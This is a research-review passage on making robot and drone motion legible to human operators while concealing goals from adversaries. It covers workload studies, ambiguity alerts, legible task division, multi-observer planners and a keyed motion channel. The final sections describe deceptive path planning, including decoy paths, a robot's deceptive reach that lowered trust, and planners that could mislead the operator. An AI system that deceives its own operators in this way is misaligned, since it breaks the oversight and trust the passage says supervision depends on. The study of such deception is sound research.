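Some evidence suggests that people cope better when the number of robots grows gradually. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people 7-second clips of simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and people had to name its colour and rate their workload. When the number of drones rose by two or four from one clip to the next, people rated their workload the same as or lower than when the number had not changed. When it rose by eight, they were less accurate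 than usual.

Small increases didn't make people more accurate, however, and Hunt and colleagues report no significance tests. The numbers also changed between clips, not during them. The researchers point out that software could do most of this kind of monitoring, so operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with unusual problems. The study gives a reason to avoid sudden jumps but little evidence about whether a 2-second interval would help.

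### Alerts for ambiguous commands

Software can also show the operator which commands are most likely to have gone wrong. Suppose it marks three of the twelve as ambiguous because a second building fits the description nearly as well, and 80% of mistakes are among those three. An operator who has time for five checks looks at the three marked vehicles and two of the others. The chance of checking a mistaken vehicle in time rises from 42% to 84%.

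It would be better still to hold the three marked vehicles for a full preview and let the other nine leave at once.

The remaining 20% is harder to catch, because the software can't mark a command as ambiguous when the right building is missing from its map. An operator who gets used to alerts might also start to assume that a vehicle without one has already been checked. Labels partly protect against both problems. If the twelve destinations appear in one list and the operator can read each in a second, the whole check takes 12 seconds, which fits within the window, and the operator doesn't have to wait for the motion to become clear.

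### Dividing the work so that people can follow it

A planner for several robots can choose which robot does which job as well as how each one moves. Habibian and Losey (2022), in *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams*, use this freedom to make a team more legible. Their program considers every way of dividing the work and every set of paths, and picks the combination that maximises:

P(division of work | motion so far)

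For the two buildings by the bridge, such a planner might send a vehicle whose routes to the warehouse and the pump house split immediately, rather than one whose routes share a road for ten minutes.

Fifty people watched videos of simulated teams and predicted what each member would do. They were more often right about the teams that divided the work legibly. Then 11 people sat beside two real robot arms and three tennis balls, and had to work out from the arms' movements which ball was left for them. They were again more often right with the legible teams, but they did not decide significantly sooner (p = .189). Like the people who supervised the shape-sorting arm, they may have preferred to wait until they were sure. For comparison, the researchers chose efficient teams that were hard to read, so the gain in accuracy would probably be smaller in an ordinary task.

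Robots could benefit from legible teammates too. In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) simulated pairs, with no human participants, in which a leader knew the order of the targets and a follower had to infer it. When the pair collected food on a large grid, the follower identified the next target about 8 to 17 steps sooner if the leader moved legibly. When the pair hunted moving prey, a legible leader cut the time from about 113 steps to 90 on the smallest grid but made no difference on larger ones. Robots that can communicate by radio don't need this, but DARPA's trials with cooperating aircraft included some with communications offline.

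Habibian and Losey also noticed that a person who joins a team doesn't need to know which arm takes which of the other balls, so the planner can treat divisions that differ only in this way as the same. An operator can often ignore even more. Twelve identical vehicles can visit twelve buildings in about 479 million ways if each takes one, but an operator who only wants the buildings inspected can confirm the command by reading a list of twelve names. If the list includes a building that shouldn't be inspected, such as the pump house, the operator can strike it off without finding out which vehicle was going there.

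## When an adversary can also read the motion

When twelve destinations reach an operator's screen over an encrypted link, only the operator sees them. But if the vehicle swings wide to show that it is going to the warehouse, anyone within sight of the road can also tell where it is going.

A preview can use a protected channel that only the operator can read, whereas legible motion is public by design, as Chang, Amir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robot Motion as a Keyed Communication Channel*. If the operator has a working link and an adversary may be watching, the vehicle should send its destination over the link and avoid exaggerating its path.

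### One path scored for several observers

Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, adapted the legibility score for a robot with both friendly and hostile observers. Each observer can see only part of the ground and has a weight from −1 (hostile) to +1 (friendly). The aim is to find the path with the highest total:

total = sum over friendly observers of weight × L + sum over hostile observers of |weight| × (1 − L)

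Here L is the legibility score for the part of the path the observer can see. The robot does well if its friends infer the goal early and its enemies infer it late or wrongly.

If a friend and an enemy have the same view and equal weights, the total is L + (1 − L) = 1 for every path, so no path scores better than another. If the friend's weight is larger, the best path is the most legible one, as it would be without the enemy. The robot can treat the two differently only where their views differ.

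Yammanuru and colleagues' planner starts with a straight path and repeatedly tries random variations. When an observer is hostile, the planner can either head for a decoy goal while in view or stay out of view as much as possible. They tested it on a flat map without obstacles and gave it each observer's field of view and assigned weight. No people took part, and the scores come from the formula that Dragan and Srinivasa use to model an observer.

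| Observers' views | Path | Legibility to friend | Legibility to enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly overlapping, near the goals | Straight | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| | Decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| | Avoidance | 0.540 | 0 |
| Friend's view lies inside the enemy's | Straight | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| | Decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |

When the friend's and enemy's views overlapped only partly, the planner made the goal clearer to the friend and less clear to the enemy. The best path passed through the area the friend could see and went around the area the enemy could see. An enemy who sees nothing is scored zero by convention, though it can still guess the goal. When the enemy could see everything the friend saw, the goal became less clear to both.

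In that scene the friend had a weight of 1 and the enemy only −0.25. By the formula above, the planned path scores 0.54, which is worse than the 0.57 for the straight path. This can happen because the software does not maximise the formula directly. For enemies, it rewards movement towards the decoy, even when this reduces clarity for the friend more than it improves concealment.

The planner also produced more extreme detours the longer it ran, much like a legibility planner without a trust region. Yammanuru and colleagues stopped it after 1,000 rounds.

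### Counting the goals each observer has left

Earlier research on plans made of named actions used a simpler measure, the number of goals an observer could not rule out. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, look for plans that leave a friend with at most j possible goals, or an adversary with at least k. For example, a robot that builds chairs and tables can show a friend that it is building a chair by picking up the seat first, since a leg could belong to either.

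In *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019) then combined the two aims in a single plan. In their example, a truck has to deliver two of four packages, two at factory A and two at factory B. The friend has a barcode database that shows which factory each loaded package came from, while the adversary can't tell the packages apart. There are six possible pairs. If the truck loads one package from each factory, the friend still has four pairs to choose from. If it loads both from factory A, the friend knows which pair is on the truck, while the adversary still has all six to consider.

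If all the goals are equally likely at the start, the adversary has at most a 1/k chance of naming the right one, and the friend has at least a 1/j chance. On three standard sets of planning problems with five candidate goals each, the adversary was left with an average of only about 1 to 1.4 more possible goals than the friend. The method also counts the goals left at the end of the plan, when it is too late for an operator to object.

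To plan this way, a robot has to know what each observer can detect, which is hard to know about an adversary. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) describes how to train agents to share or hide a goal without an explicit model of the other agent. But a robot still has to know something about how its observers differ to favour one over the other. Kulkarni and colleagues note that there is nothing to balance if both observers have the same sensor model, which in their framework includes prior communication and background knowledge as well as hardware.

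An adversary may also have a copy of the planning software. Sreedharan and colleagues note that such an adversary could enter each candidate goal in turn and see which one produces the observed behaviour. To prevent this, they combine the true goal with k − 1 others chosen at random, then run the planner on a random goal from that set. The robot follows a plan that reaches its true goal but looks to the adversary like the plan the software produced. Even an adversary who knows this procedure has at most a 1/k chance of identifying the true goal.

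### What the operator gains from knowing the command

The operator and an adversary can draw different conclusions from the same movement because only the operator knows the command. Suppose the vehicle is at (0,0), 5 units from each of four buildings. The warehouse (4,3) and garage (4,−3) are to the east, and the pump house (−4,3) and workshop (−4,−3) are to the west. The operator has asked for "the building by the bridge", which could mean only the warehouse or the pump house. The adversary considers all four buildings equally likely.

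The vehicle is going to the warehouse and begins by driving 2 units due east. Scoring this movement by path length gives the warehouse and the garage a weight of 0.55 each, and the pump house and the workshop 0.02 each. If the operator thought the two buildings by the bridge were equally likely, they now give the warehouse a probability of 0.96. The adversary gives it 0.48, because the garage fits the movement just as well. The whole trip is 12% longer than the direct route.

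The operator and the adversary have both learned that the vehicle is going east. That answers the operator's question but leaves the adversary with two buildings to choose between. Anyone with the same view and the same idea of efficiency will change the odds between two given buildings by the same factor, so the operator's advantage comes entirely from starting with a shorter list of possible destinations. Here the factor is about 22 in favor of the warehouse over the pump house.

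This also works when the vehicle has misunderstood the operator. Suppose the operator meant the warehouse and initially gave the pump house a probability of 0.10. After seeing the vehicle drive 2 units west, the operator raises that probability to 0.71 and has good reason to stop the vehicle, while the adversary still can't tell whether it is heading for the pump house or the workshop.

This advantage is only a head start. If the vehicle turns towards the warehouse after travelling 2 units east, the probability the adversary assigns to the warehouse reaches 0.80 one unit later. There may be no head start if the adversary has intercepted the command, or if the pump house and the warehouse are the only buildings on the site. A head start also doesn't help if the adversary only needs to know which road to watch, because knowing that the vehicle is going east is enough for that.

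It also doesn't help if the vehicle is likely to confuse two buildings on the same side. An operator who wants to know whether it has chosen the warehouse or the garage learns nothing from the drive east. One unit after the turn, the operator would give the warehouse a probability of 0.82, hardly more than the adversary's 0.80, so any motion that shows the operator the vehicle's choice here also shows the adversary.

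Yammanuru and colleagues' planner can't use what the operator knows, because it assumes every observer considers all goals equally likely. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) state in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that the prior belongs to whoever is inferring the goal, a principle the planner leaves out. A planner for this situation would need separate goal probabilities for the operator and the adversary.

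The adversary's probabilities will also change with experience. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated 400 trips on grid maps with five candidate goals. The observer, a neural network, guessed the goal after seeing roughly the first half of each path, then received the correct answer. Existing concealment methods worked at first but became less effective as the observer learned. Cao and colleagues' planner, which anticipates that learning and keeps changing its paths, concealed the goal best, although its paths were slightly longer. An operator would probably also find a vehicle that moved this way hard to read.

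### A message that needs a key

Chang and colleagues put a protected message into robot movement that anyone can watch. Their software adds a slight jitter to the robot's actions, with a different pattern for each possible message. A secret key determines the patterns. Someone with the key can record the robot, generate the pattern for every possible message, and pick the message whose pattern best matches the recording.

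They tested this on four wheeled robots, each of which sent a message giving its destination, one of four places. Ten seconds of motion-capture recording, about a quarter of the trip, was enough to decode all four messages correctly in all 20 runs. Decoding with the wrong key gave the right answer 24.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

The key protects the message but not the route. An adversary who ignores the jitter can still see the vehicle turn towards the warehouse, so the message stays secret only while the route is ambiguous. The operator can't read the jitter by eye either, and needs a camera and decoding software. The decoded message would be much like a label on a screen, but slower to arrive. Signalling this way could be useful when the radio is jammed, although Chang and colleagues warn that an old recording would still decode as a valid message.

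### The same mathematics turned to deception

A planner that can make the true goal seem more probable can just as easily do this for a false one. In her thesis, Dragan describes paths that suggest a decoy, alternate between two goals, or keep both equally likely. With two candidate goals, suggesting the decoy is the same as minimising legibility. In an online test with 313 usable responses, the decoy path misled people most, followed by the path that kept both goals equally likely.

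This kind of deception relies on the observer expecting efficient movement. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), for instance, assumes a passive adversary who expects every robot to take the best path. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) considers the opposite extreme, an observer who expects so little efficiency that every goal stays equally likely whatever the robot does. Neither deceptive nor legible motion would change this observer's beliefs about the goal.

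A movement can reveal a robot's goal to some observers and mislead others. If a robot always sets off towards the building it is not going to, someone who knows this habit can infer the goal from the first metre, while everyone else gets it wrong. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this for people using an assistant. If someone rewires the interface so that every goal leads to the wrong outcome, the user's behaviour still reveals just as much about which goal they were pursuing. A planner that maximised only this kind of information could therefore produce motion that misled the operator.

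People may not recognise when a robot is deceiving them. Dragan had 12 people play a game in which they tried to guess which of two bottles a robot would take and grab it first. After two honest practice rounds, the robot made a deceptive reach. Seven people thought the robot had deceived them on purpose. The other five thought the deception was unintentional, and three of them attributed the odd movement to how they thought the arm worked. Trust in the robot fell significantly across the group, though the size of the drop is uncertain with so few people.

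An operator who sees the vehicle set off to the east can't tell from the movement alone whether it is revealing or hiding its goal. Motion confirms an interpretation only if the planner is built to reveal the true goal and the operator knows that it is. If the vehicle can also hide its goal, the operator's screen should show which setting is on. While the vehicle is hiding its goal, a turn towards the wrong building is not evidence of a misunderstanding, and the operator has to rely on the protected label. If that label is wrong, the vehicle's movement may not reveal the error until the final approach.
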